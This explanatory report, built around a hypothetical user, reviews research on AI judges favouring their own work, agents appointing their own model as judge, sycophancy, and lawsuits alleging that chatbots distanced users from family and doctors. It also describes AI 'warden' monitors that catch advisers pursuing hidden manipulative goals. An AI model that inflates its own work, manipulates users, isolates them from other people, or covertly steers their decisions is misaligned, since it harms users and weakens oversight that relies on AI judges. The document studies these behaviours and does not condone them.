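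Earlier studies often lacked such controls. If a model can't answer a question, it will also have trouble recognising the right answer, so it may vote for its own wrong answer even if it has no bias towards itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by checking how a judge votes when another model's answer replaces its own. After the correction, only 51% of the examples in previous findings remained statistically significant.

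In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled selections as either the judge's own or the work of "another language model", and half the labels were false. The same selections scored on average 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own, whoever had really made them. All ten judges showed a difference in this direction. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered those of work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second.

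When the researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals, judges gave proposals labelled as their own higher marks overall, by about 0.2 points out of 10, but lower marks for feasibility.

Other tests found smaller effects. *The Quiet Bundling* tested two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on code labelled as the work of Claude, Codex, a human or nobody. Neither agent meaningfully favoured its own company's code, and both gave slightly higher grades to code they believed a human had written. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when they believe Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the card, puts the bias at under 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and higher for the smaller model Haiku 4.5.

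Despite these figures, newer models can still show the bias. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Opus 4.6, added 0.28 points out of 7 to work with its own label in Chae and colleagues' study. The task may matter as much as the model. Nobody can check whether a set of story ingredients is original the way a judge can check whether code works, so a label has more room to influence the score. If that is the reason, labels could matter for Ruth's question, because whether her nephew's influence is undue is also a matter of judgement. But rating a transcript takes judgement too, and the effect there was small.

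*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic that automatically generates tests of a chosen behaviour. One set of tests asked 16 models to act as neutral judges when one of the options was supposedly their own. When the researchers let Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer, it favoured itself less. This was because it more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it spread its choices more evenly over the other options. Declining is sensible when the task is to choose between abstracts, but Ruth still needs to know whether someone is manipulating her, so an assistant that declined to judge would have to refer her to someone who can help.

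### Choosing who judges

A model with a conflict of interest could hand the decision to another judge, but then it has to choose that judge. *The Quiet Bundling* began with a class project in which Claude Code built a council of five AI models and always made Claude the chairman. The researchers then gave Claude Code and Codex 30 assignments that involved setting up a system of judges, in areas such as election certification and contract arbitration. When the agents could name any model, both almost always appointed their own.

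Codex often changed its choice when the prompt recommended another model, but Claude Code did not. Even when told that a competitor was more reliable, Claude Code chose Claude 92% of the time. When the researchers ran the same underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, through the API without Claude Code's built-in instructions and tools, the figure dropped to 7%. They suspect that something in those instructions or tools steers the model towards Claude. In a related test about which company's AI service to build into a program, the model cited one of the tools in its reasoning as grounds for choosing Anthropic's.

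Together with the effect of the system prompt on GPT-4o, this suggests that testing the model alone could miss much of a finished product's preference for itself. A developer could truthfully report that its model showed no such preference and still sell Ruth an assistant that did. If she asked that assistant who should give her a second opinion about her nephew, it might suggest another copy of itself. The experiments let the agents choose only among AI judges, so they don't show how often an assistant would pass over a solicitor or a friend.

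### Going easy on its own work

Judging one's own past actions is different from judging work that carries one's name. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied how ten models rate actions they have just taken. In one experiment, a model wrote a patch, a change meant to fix a fault in a program, and then rated how likely it was to be correct. The researchers ran the program's own tests to check whether the patch worked. They compared ratings the model gave in the same reply as the patch, in its next reply, and in a fresh conversation where the user supplied the patch.

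They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with a tie counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

When the model rated the patch in a fresh conversation, the score was 0.99, meaning it ranked about one pair in a hundred wrongly. When it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply, the score fell to 0.89, or about one pair in nine ranked wrongly. When it rated the patch in its next reply, the score was 0.92. The scores fell mainly because the model overrated its faulty patches. Its ratings of working patches rose less, so the two groups became harder to tell apart.

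The layout of the conversation alone did not explain this, since the score stayed at 0.99 when the judge rated another model's patches in the same layouts. Stating who had written a patch didn't explain it either. In a fresh conversation, average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point out of 10 whether the prompt attributed the patch to the judge, another model or nobody. The effect was larger when the judge had actually written the patch and the conversation presented it as the judge's own earlier work.

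This result is closer than it seems to the finding by Chae and colleagues that a label alone changes scores. A difference of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the scale, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of stated authorship weak because they compare it with the much larger effect of having just done the work, whereas only the labels changed in Chae and colleagues' design.

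Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias in a related test of code ratings, although it had helped the same model in the tests by Gupta and colleagues. It may have helped there because those tests told the model that one option was its own, so a little thought was enough to reveal the conflict. A request to rate a patch contains no such cue.

Ruth's assistant would be in a similar position if it advised her to keep the house and she then asked, in the same conversation, whether that was good advice. A second opinion in a new conversation would probably be more reliable, provided she gave it the same facts. The effect is less clear when an assistant carries a memory from one conversation to the next. A note that it once advised Ruth to stay may act like a mere statement of authorship and have little effect, but a memory that brings back the original exchange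 could have a larger one. Khullar and colleagues did not study long histories, and they note that their tasks were simple.

### A shared taste for AI writing

A model that does not recognise its own work may still favour text written by language models in general. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) collected product descriptions from an online shop and had language models write new descriptions of the same products. They then asked models which of two products to recommend to a client, when the only difference was who had written the description. The version they published in *PNAS* in 2025 used 109 products, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film summaries, with five models as both writers and judges.

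All five models favoured products with descriptions written by GPT-4, choosing them between 77% and 95% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time. The models were supposed to choose a product, so they were in effect treating the style of the description as evidence of the product's quality. The results for abstracts are less clear. In the 2024 version, the human judges also preferred GPT-4's abstracts to the originals 60% of the time, so the models may partly have been recognising better writing. The human judges were research assistants, and Laurito and colleagues describe that comparison as preliminary.

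This could be self-preference if each model mainly liked its own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested that by reanalysing the published data. For each type of text, the results form a grid with five writers and five judges. Let *y*ᵢⱼ be the share of choices in which judge *j* preferred writer *i*'s text to the human text. Żatuchin breaks it into parts:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *γ*[*i* = *j*] + *e*ᵢⱼ

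Here *μ* is a general level, *a*ᵢ is how much all the judges favour writer *i*, *b*ⱼ is how much judge *j* favours AI text in general, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the unexplained remainder. The term *γ* applies only when the writer and judge are the same model, so it measures any extra preference a model has for its own text. In a complete grid, *γ* equals the average of the five cells where a model judges itself minus the average of the other twenty. For products, those averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, an extra preference of 1.3 percentage points.

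Over all three types of text, the extra preference *γ* was +0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. To test whether chance could explain this, Żatuchin rearranged which judge counted as "self" for each writer in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen arrangements gave a result at least as large, so the preference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14). The test would very probably have detected a preference of five points, but it can't rule out one of two or three. For comparison, the models chose products with GPT-4's descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did.

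Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business. The calculations use the original researchers' public data, so others can check them. A larger limitation is that the five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues in which 20 judges compared texts of equal quality. Eight favoured themselves and nine marked themselves down, which is evidence against a general tendency for models to prefer their own writing.

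Żatuchin found a large preference for a model's own text, 14.8 points, in data from a 2024 study by H. Tan and colleagues. In that study, four models answered questions using one passage from a search and another written by a language model. But a passage that a model writes itself also tends to repeat what it already believes, so we can't tell from this study whether the models favoured the text because it was their own or because they agreed with it. Similarly, if Ruth's assistant trusts its earlier advice more than her nephew's letter, it may be favouring itself, or it may still hold the opinion that led to the advice.

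### Advice that favours AI

Models also seem to overrate AI as a subject. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for the five best options in questions about investments, studies, careers and new businesses. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first. This doesn't prove a bias, because nobody knows how often AI should appear, and asking for the best or most promising options at that moment may have encouraged models to name it.

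Models overestimated actual pay for AI jobs by 7.5 percentage points more than for closely matched jobs outside AI. In a second test, where the researchers changed only the job title, an AI title raised the predicted salary by about 10%, although the AI jobs in the sample actually paid only 2.7% more. The models also estimated how many degrees and other qualifications university programmes had awarded, and their overestimates were about 28% greater for AI programmes than for other computing programmes. The differences were in the same direction for all 11 models on both salaries and degrees.

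This might matter if the fund that the bank's adviser recommends to Ruth invests in AI companies, since her assistant could be too optimistic about it. Whether models trust AI as an adviser is a separate question, which Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested more directly in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. In experiments from 2024, they asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm for tasks ranging from recommending music to flying a plane. The models rated the human higher, on average by between 5 and 31 points out of 100. Describing the algorithm as an AI agent based on a language model lowered their trust in it.

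The models behaved differently when they had evidence. The researchers showed them ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, with the outcomes, and asked them to bet on one of the two. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the human expert was the more accurate predictor half the time. Most of the models still bet on the algorithm too often, and many missed it when the human expert had the better record. So a model could state that it trusted people more and still favour the algorithm in its bets.

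The researchers repeated the experiments in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 models. The newer models were much better at picking the stronger predictor, and their bets showed only traces of the bias towards algorithms. Their stated trust, however, had shifted towards algorithms. On average they rated people and algorithms about equally, and they put the algorithm first more often than the older models had. A developer would need to repeat such tests with each new model, because both the size and the direction of the bias can change.

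### The nephew and the bank's adviser

These effects may not all work against a rival, and they may differ for humans and AIs. The preference for a known identity mainly concerns other AIs, because Lehr and colleagues compared models with models, and the label in Chae and colleagues' study was "another language model". Ruth's assistant may be a little too critical of the bank's adviser if it knows the adviser runs on a competitor's model, and too lenient if both run on the same model. The results are much less relevant to her nephew. Coding agents gave a small advantage to work with a human's name, which suggests that an assistant would not automatically mark him down for being human.

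The preference for AI writing also works against him in another way. Suppose he sends Ruth an awkward letter about the flat, and the bank's adviser sends a polished summary of its fund. If her assistant judges the proposals partly by their prose, he loses ground to the bank. He could reduce the disadvantage by having a chatbot write the letter, but it might then sound less like him to Ruth. The same preference could make the assistant too slow to suspect the bank's adviser, because that is the competitor that most resembles it.

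The assistant can be lenient towards its own acts without thinking worse of anyone else. It could judge the nephew's late-night calls correctly and still excuse its own stories about fraud. But this leniency can hurt any rival who disputes its advice, whether that is the bank's adviser or the nephew, because an assistant that is too sure of its advice is too quick to suspect anyone who talks Ruth out of following it.

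The sizes of these effects can't be added up, because a 0.43-point change in a score for story ingredients and a 65.6% rate of favouring one's own side in business decisions measure different things in different models. When the bank's adviser belongs to another company, the assistant's preference for AI prose would favour that adviser, but its preference for its own identity would count against it. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

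None of these experiments tests how a model judges someone's influence on a person it has been advising. Lehr and colleagues' study, with its hospital chatbot, comes closest to testing this with an AI rival, and the bets in Bo and colleagues' study come closest to testing it with a choice between a human and an AI. In both, the parties were new to the model, and it had given no earlier advice that they might contradict. Khullar and colleagues did give the model its own work to defend, but that work was a code patch it had written moments before. Ruth's assistant would be defending two years of advice to someone who has come to rely on it, and it could be more or less lenient toward that advice than the model was toward its code.

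## How do AI assistants speak about the other people in a user's life?

Records of real conversations are closer to Ruth's situation than those experiments are, because some records show an assistant talking to someone who relies on it about that person's relative or partner. The most detailed public accounts come from lawsuits, where the plaintiffs choose which passages to quote. Researchers have studied far larger samples in less detail, usually without knowing whether what the assistant said about someone was true.

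### What the lawsuits allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in August 2025, after their sixteen-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes the complaint as alleging that the chatbot, which Adam first used for homework, moved into "the role of confidant and therapist". In an exchange reproduced in the complaint, Adam said he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT answered that his brother might love him but had met only the side of Adam that Adam let him see, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was still there as his friend.

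That reply compares the brother unfavorably with ChatGPT because he knew less, though it doesn't accuse him of anything. He knew less only because Adam had told him less, which Adam could have changed by talking to him. ChatGPT knew the brother only from what Adam had typed, so it couldn't judge how well he understood Adam.

The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died in July 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to keep his distance from them while his mental health was getting worse. When he felt guilty about not contacting his mother on her birthday, according to their complaint, ChatGPT told him that he didn't owe anyone his presence just because of a date on the calendar. TechCrunch reported in November 2025 that Shamblin had never told ChatGPT anything to suggest a bad relationship with his family. If his mother had been cruel, a good friend might have told him what ChatGPT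 did.

Two lawsuits involve other kinds of rival. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT had told him that his mother was spying on him and that his friends were trying to kill him (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT advised her not to tell a doctor that she was reducing her medication (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). If that is true, ChatGPT shut her doctors out of the decision without criticizing them.

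OpenAI contests these claims. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, it denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had been at risk long before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use. It called Shamblin's death heartbreaking and said that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. In February 2026, it withdrew GPT-4o, the model these claims mainly concern, from its consumer app.

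Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* relies mainly on product liability and negligence, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively and failed to warn people about it. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service", according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees that ChatGPT is not a product, the stricter rules on defective products will not apply. A California court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Raine and Shamblin suits among those that the families' lawyers and the court have been coordinating. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco by 1 December 2026. He had approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August (MLex's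 *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). The allegations remain unproven.

Even if the families prove every quotation, the suits cannot show how often assistants talk this way, because people don't sue over conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a user to contact his family.

### Verdicts on partners and relatives

The best evidence on frequency comes from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million of these conversations, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave someone "disempowered", meaning that the person holds false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. They rated each of these risks as none, mild, moderate or severe.

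Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might badly distort someone's view of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But people mostly use Claude for technical work, which seldom carries these risks. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

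The researchers then grouped the riskier conversations and had a model summarise each group. When users left value judgments to Claude, it most often judged someone's character, usually that of a person in the user's life. In one group of severe cases, Claude labelled romantic partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "gaslighting" and told users to leave or block them. Those users had asked whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner loved them, or, like Ruth, whether something was manipulation. They rarely disputed the answer. When the risk was a false belief, the belief was most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling.

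Some of those partners may well have been abusive. The researchers couldn't check, but they count a confident verdict as a risk if the user relies on it in place of her own judgment, whether or not the partner was abusive. The 8% therefore measures how often a mistake by Claude could have done damage, rather than how often Claude was mistaken.

Claude Opus 4.5 did the classifying, so Claude was also judging itself. If models rate their own family's conduct too leniently, the true rates could be higher. The researchers compared its ratings with human ones, and more than 95% were within one level of each other. But the scale has only four levels, so the ratings could still often differ on whether a case is mild or moderate.

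Sharma and colleagues also looked at 3,850 conversations in which people showed moderate or severe reliance on Claude. Most had some human support, but about a quarter had little or none, because the people who might have helped were absent, estranged or rejected by the user. Some said their families would be no help. The summaries also describe users who avoided other people even though Claude had recommended turning to them. So heavy reliance on an assistant doesn't prove that the assistant drove anyone away. People may turn to it because they are already lonely, and a single conversation can't show which came first.

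### Offering itself instead

An assistant can also displace other people by presenting itself as a source of comfort. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this and eight other behaviours, including flattery and tricks to prolong a conversation. Its results, first published in May 2026, now cover 26 models, including four released in September.

Their test uses 969 opening messages. Of these, 322 come unaltered from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. The rest are real messages that language models rewrote to make bad replies more likely. Each message comes with a list of rules that a reply might break, and a judge model checks the reply against them. One rule is that a model must not present itself as able to comfort someone, or as a replacement for human connection, when the person is in distress or having trouble with a relationship.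 The models broke this rule in 63% of the replies checked for it.

The researchers chose messages that had already drawn bad replies from older models, so the 63% figure measures how models behave under conditions likely to produce failures, not how often assistants do this in sad conversations generally. The rule is also strict. If Ruth wrote that her nephew hadn't rung for a week and the assistant replied that it was always there for her, the reply would probably fail, even if the assistant said only good things about him. The paper discloses that lawyers involved in cases over young people's deaths helped to develop the rules.

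The comparison between models is more useful than the absolute rates. Across all the rules, xAI's Grok 3 failed 67.3% of checks, and Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8%. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, though both score higher than Grok 4.7 on general ability, so ability alone doesn't prevent the behaviour. Extra reasoning time didn't help either, since Claude Opus 4.6 failed 30.8% of checks without it and between 30.9% and 31.6% with it. Grok's large improvement suggests that a developer can train much of this behaviour out of a model.

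Opening messages are an easier test than two years of conversation, so the researchers also ran 16 models through 229 real conversations of two to five turns. In each one, ChatGPT's first reply had been acceptable and a later one had not. Grok 4.7 broke at least one rule in 39% of these conversations, compared with 32% of the opening messages, partly because it had more chances to. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from sixth place on the opening messages to fourteenth. A developer who tested only first replies would have missed these differences, and five turns is still very short compared with Ruth's history with her assistant.

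*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) followed people over longer periods, using 114 conversation histories that 110 adults had donated from the AI companion services Character.AI and Replika. The researchers listed 14 signs that someone may be relying too much on a companion for emotional support, and separately recorded any visible harm. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Visible harm appeared in 12 histories (10.5%).

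Twelve cases are too few to show which signs lead to harm. The researchers found that no single sign reliably led to harm, and that the same behaviour meant different things depending on whether it came with, for example, distress, deference to the AI or a lack of other support. They recommend that companies respond to patterns that recur and build up. Open-source language models could detect 12 of the 14 signs reasonably well, so automatic monitoring for such patterns may be feasible. However, this monitoring would cover the user's behaviour. It could detect that Ruth had begun asking the assistant to settle every small decision, but a separate check would be needed for what the assistant was saying about her nephew.

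### Taking sides in a quarrel

Unlike these studies, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026), directly tested what such talk does to a relationship. The researchers first compared replies from 11 models with replies from people and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often. They also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They picked posts where readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong, and the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

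An assistant usually hears only one side of a quarrel, but that does not explain why it favoured the person telling the story in that second result. The Reddit readers had also heard only the author's side, and they did not simply accept it.

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in total. Some participants dealt with an AI that took their side in a dispute, and others with one that did not. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives. People whose AI sided with them became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

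So an assistant could damage Ruth's relationship with her nephew without calling him manipulative. If it tells her she was right to hang up on him, she may wait for him to apologise while he waits for her to do so. The experiments measured what people said they would do soon afterwards, so they do not show how many relationships suffered in the end.

An AI that sides with people may also lead them to ask it for more verdicts. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined how often people ask an AI to decide personal matters for them rather than help them think, using 95,000 messages from 1,015 people in a long-running study of sycophantic AI. Models that leaned towards a particular perspective led people to hand over more of their judgments. People in a smaller group, who donated their chat histories, underestimated how often they did this, and many were unhappy when they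 saw the results.

### Three explanations

An assistant might speak badly of a user's relatives, or put itself ahead of them, for at least three reasons. It may be repeating the user's own grievance. Its training may have rewarded whatever pleases people and brings them back. Or it may favour itself, as models do in some of the self-preference experiments. These explanations can overlap, because training that rewards pleasing people can produce an assistant that repeats their grievances.

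The first explanation fits most of the evidence from ordinary conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude most often led users to a false belief by agreeing with something they already thought, and that people who received verdicts on their partners had nearly always asked for them. The explanation fits the Shamblin complaint less well if he had voiced no grievance against his family. It also does not easily account for the reply about Adam Raine's brother, because Adam had just said he felt close to his brother, and an assistant that echoed him would have praised the brother. But the assistant might still have been flattering Adam by telling him that he had depths his family could not see.

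OpenAI has provided some evidence for the second explanation. In April 2025 it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published the next month, it partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ratings of Claude also support this explanation. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The exceptions were conversations in which users had clearly come to regret an action or a judgment.

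But a rating affects a model only if training uses it. Developers often train a *preference model* to predict which replies people will prefer, and use its scores to train the assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models favoured disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and looked at the answers the preference model scored highest. The share of disempowering answers among these changed little when the top scorers were drawn from a larger set. If the preference model had strongly rewarded such behaviour, the share should have risen.

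This counts against the second explanation for one model at one stage of its training. It is not very reassuring, because the preference model did not discourage the behaviour either. The prompts were artificial, and "disempowering" covers much more than disparaging someone's relatives. Preferring a reply is also different from returning the next day, and none of these results tests a system that a developer has rewarded for return visits.

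The third explanation has the least direct evidence. Huang and colleagues give an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 presented itself as the one who understood a user's work. ChatGPT's alleged reply to Adam Raine made a similar comparison. Both look like self-promotion, but a model that had learned only that people like to feel understood could have produced the same words. Transcripts alone will not distinguish between the explanations, which predict many of the same sentences.

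### Evidence that would tell them apart

An experiment could separate them by changing one feature of a case at a time. Suppose researchers write a conversation in which Ruth describes her nephew's visits and asks whether he is manipulating her. What he does stays the same throughout, but three other things vary. Ruth is either angry with him or calm. He offers to take over either her paperwork, which would reduce her use of the assistant, or her garden, which would not. And earlier in the conversation the assistant has either advised her to keep the house or given no opinion. That makes eight versions. Let *V* be the assistant's answer on a scale from 0 (certainly not manipulating her) to 100 (certainly manipulating her). A simple model of the results is

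*V* = *k* + *αg* + *βr* + *γd*

where *g* is 1 if Ruth is angry, *r* is 1 if the nephew offers to do her paperwork, *d* is 1 if the assistant has already advised her to stay, and each is otherwise 0. *k* is the answer when all three are 0. A large *α* would mean that the assistant echoes her mood, a large *β* that it resists people who would reduce its use, and a large *γ* that it defends its own advice.

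Some of these effects could be reasonable. Ruth's anger might mean that her nephew has treated her badly, and handling her paperwork would give him access to her money if he is dishonest. Earlier advice to stay may contain information about why moving is a bad idea. A second set of conversations can control for this by attributing the same advice to a human friend and giving the case to a model that has not advised Ruth. If *γ* is 12 points when the assistant gave the advice and 4 when the friend did, only the 8-point difference suggests that the assistant is defending its own position. The same comparison would help with *β*, since the risk to Ruth's money is the same whoever has been doing her paperwork until now.

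The experiment would show what the assistant's verdicts depend on but not why. To test the second explanation, a developer could run the experiment on versions of the model saved before and after the training stage that uses people's ratings, and before and after any stage that rewards return visits. If *α* were small before the ratings stage and large after it, the ratings would be the likely cause. Outsiders usually cannot do this, because developers rarely release intermediate versions.

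Anyone can run a cruder test. Ruth could tell the assistant, in separate conversations, that her nephew is controlling her, that the bank's AI is, and that the assistant itself is. An assistant that just repeats grievances should agree all three times. If it agrees about the nephew and the bank's AI but explains at length why she is wrong about itself, it may be favouring itself. But it may also have better evidence about its own conduct than about theirs, so the result would be a reason to look further. The test would also need more than one conversation of each kind.

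### What the developers' rules cover

OpenAI's published Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The company added a section on respecting real-world ties in October 2025, by which time Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin had both died. The section discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, including in relationship advice. OpenAI gave it the highest level of authority, so neither users nor businesses that build on its models could switch it off.

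In the litigation, Bowen Wan's parents argue that the Model Spec made its ban on reproducing copyrighted text a firm rule but gave its guidance on medical advice less authority, IBTimes UK reports. They say OpenAI knew how to write a rule that users could not override and chose not to write one for medical advice, where their daughter needed it.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets. Instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what people value, and OpenAI wants its models to use judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. Several of the five values are relevant to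 Ruth's question but don't settle it. The assistant might warn her about her nephew out of care, or leave the matter to her out of respect for her agency, but neither value requires it to take into account that it has been arguing against him.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids Claude to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their reason. It also says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. Claude should not encourage people to rely on it more than they would endorse on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide that support while showing that it cares about their having other people to turn to.

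The disclosure test would catch an assistant that was deliberately turning Ruth against her nephew. Like the dishonesty test for fraudulent calumny, it would miss an assistant that sincerely believed the nephew was manipulating her, because that assistant would be comfortable telling her what it was doing.

Two other parts of the constitution come closer to a rule about judging rivals. The first says Claude should weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm that its own behaviour could cause Anthropic, but otherwise give the company's interests no special weight when informing or advising people. If Ruth's assistant were Claude and her bank's adviser ran on a competitor's model, this would forbid Claude to rate the adviser lower for Anthropic's benefit. The second says Claude should show no special leniency when asked to evaluate or monitor other models, including copies of itself. That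 would apply if the bank's adviser also ran on Claude. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec similarly barred models from pursuing goals such as their own preservation or revenue for OpenAI.

These provisions address the developer's interests, an AI's goals, and leniency towards other models. They do not cover undue harshness towards a human who disagrees with the assistant, or how much weight the assistant should give its own past advice when someone disputes it. An assistant could follow all of them and still tell Ruth that her nephew was manipulating her, without mentioning that it had advised her for two years against what he proposed.

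The rules on human ties could also lead the assistant to make the opposite error and judge a user's nephew harmless when he really is trying to get her house. They don't protect the bank's adviser either, because it is not one of her real-world ties.

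## What happens when an AI warns people that another AI is steering them?

Suppose Ruth's bank has set up its AI adviser to sell her the fund because of the fees. If her own assistant could read her conversation with the adviser as it happened, it could warn her before she moved her savings. In 2026, several research groups tested such warnings, and most found that they made people harder to steer. Few checked whether the warnings also turned people against honest advisers.

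*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a second AI, called a *warden*, watches a conversation between a person and an AI and privately warns the person of manipulation.

### The warden study

Each of the 120 participants made four decisions, each after a conversation with an AI adviser. They chose between two job candidates, decided which folders a coding agent could open, picked a bold or a safe plan to present to a board, and invested in one of three simulated funds. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired or selling the fund with the high broker's fee. In the other two, it gave honest help.

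Some participants also had a warden, a second AI that read the adviser's messages. After each message, the warden either sent nothing or sent the participant a short private note with a risk rating and one suggested action. It could not see the adviser's private reasoning or block its messages. The adviser ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the warden on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model.

Advisers with a hidden goal got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Their success rate fell by 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file task and 38 in the board task. It fell by only 19 points in the hiring task, a drop that could be due to chance.

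Honest advisers became less effective too. Among people who talked to one, those with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than those without. If the two groups were roughly the same size, each had about 120 honest conversations, so the difference is about ten decisions, and chance could account for much of it.

The researchers also ran 16,212 conversations in which a language model played the person making the decision. These covered 14 situations, including a vote, a sales call and a request for classified files. In the main set of 9,408 conversations, wardens cut the success rate of hidden goals from 34.7% to 12.3%, and honest advisers lost 14.8 points. With so many conversations, the honest advisers' loss is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the simulated people followed the warden's advice far more closely than the real participants, and Wachowiak and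 colleagues recommend using the simulation to compare wardens, not to estimate how easily people can be manipulated.

A warden did not have to be as capable as the adviser to be effective. Advisers achieved their hidden goals 13.5% of the time against wardens no more capable than the simulated person, and 10.8% of the time against wardens as capable as the adviser. This is better than Christiano's argument suggests, because that argument assumed a defender as skilled as the attacker. But the advisers may have been easy to catch. One tried to make a participant feel guilty about "settling for a runner-up spot", and catching a subtler adviser might take a stronger warden.

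The explanation in the warning seems to matter. When wardens could send only a fixed notice of risk, hidden goals succeeded 23 percentage points more often than when wardens could explain what was wrong. The researchers tested this only on simulated people.

### When does a warden do more good than harm?

The answer depends on how many advisers have a hidden goal. Call that share *q*. Let *a* be the number of bad decisions a warden prevents per hundred conversations with such advisers, and *c* the number of good decisions it spoils per hundred conversations with honest ones. Over a hundred mixed conversations, it prevents *qa* bad decisions and spoils (1 − *q*)*c* good ones. If each counts equally, the two balance when

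*q* = *c* / (*a* + *c*)

In the user study, *a* was 35.0 and *c* was 8.6, so the break-even point is 8.6/43.6, or about 20%. In the simulation, *a* was 22.3 and *c* was 14.8, which gives about 40%. Wachowiak and colleagues also report simulation figures statistically adjusted for the situation, the simulated person's personality and the model family, which give a break-even point of about 30%.

Half the advisers in the user study had a hidden goal, so the warden was well worth having. If only 5% had one, the warden would prevent about two bad decisions per hundred conversations and spoil about eight good ones. Nobody knows the true share among commercial advisers, and it probably varies a lot. It might make sense for Ruth to turn a warden on when she talks to an AI that earns a fee from her decision, and leave it off when she asks for a recipe.

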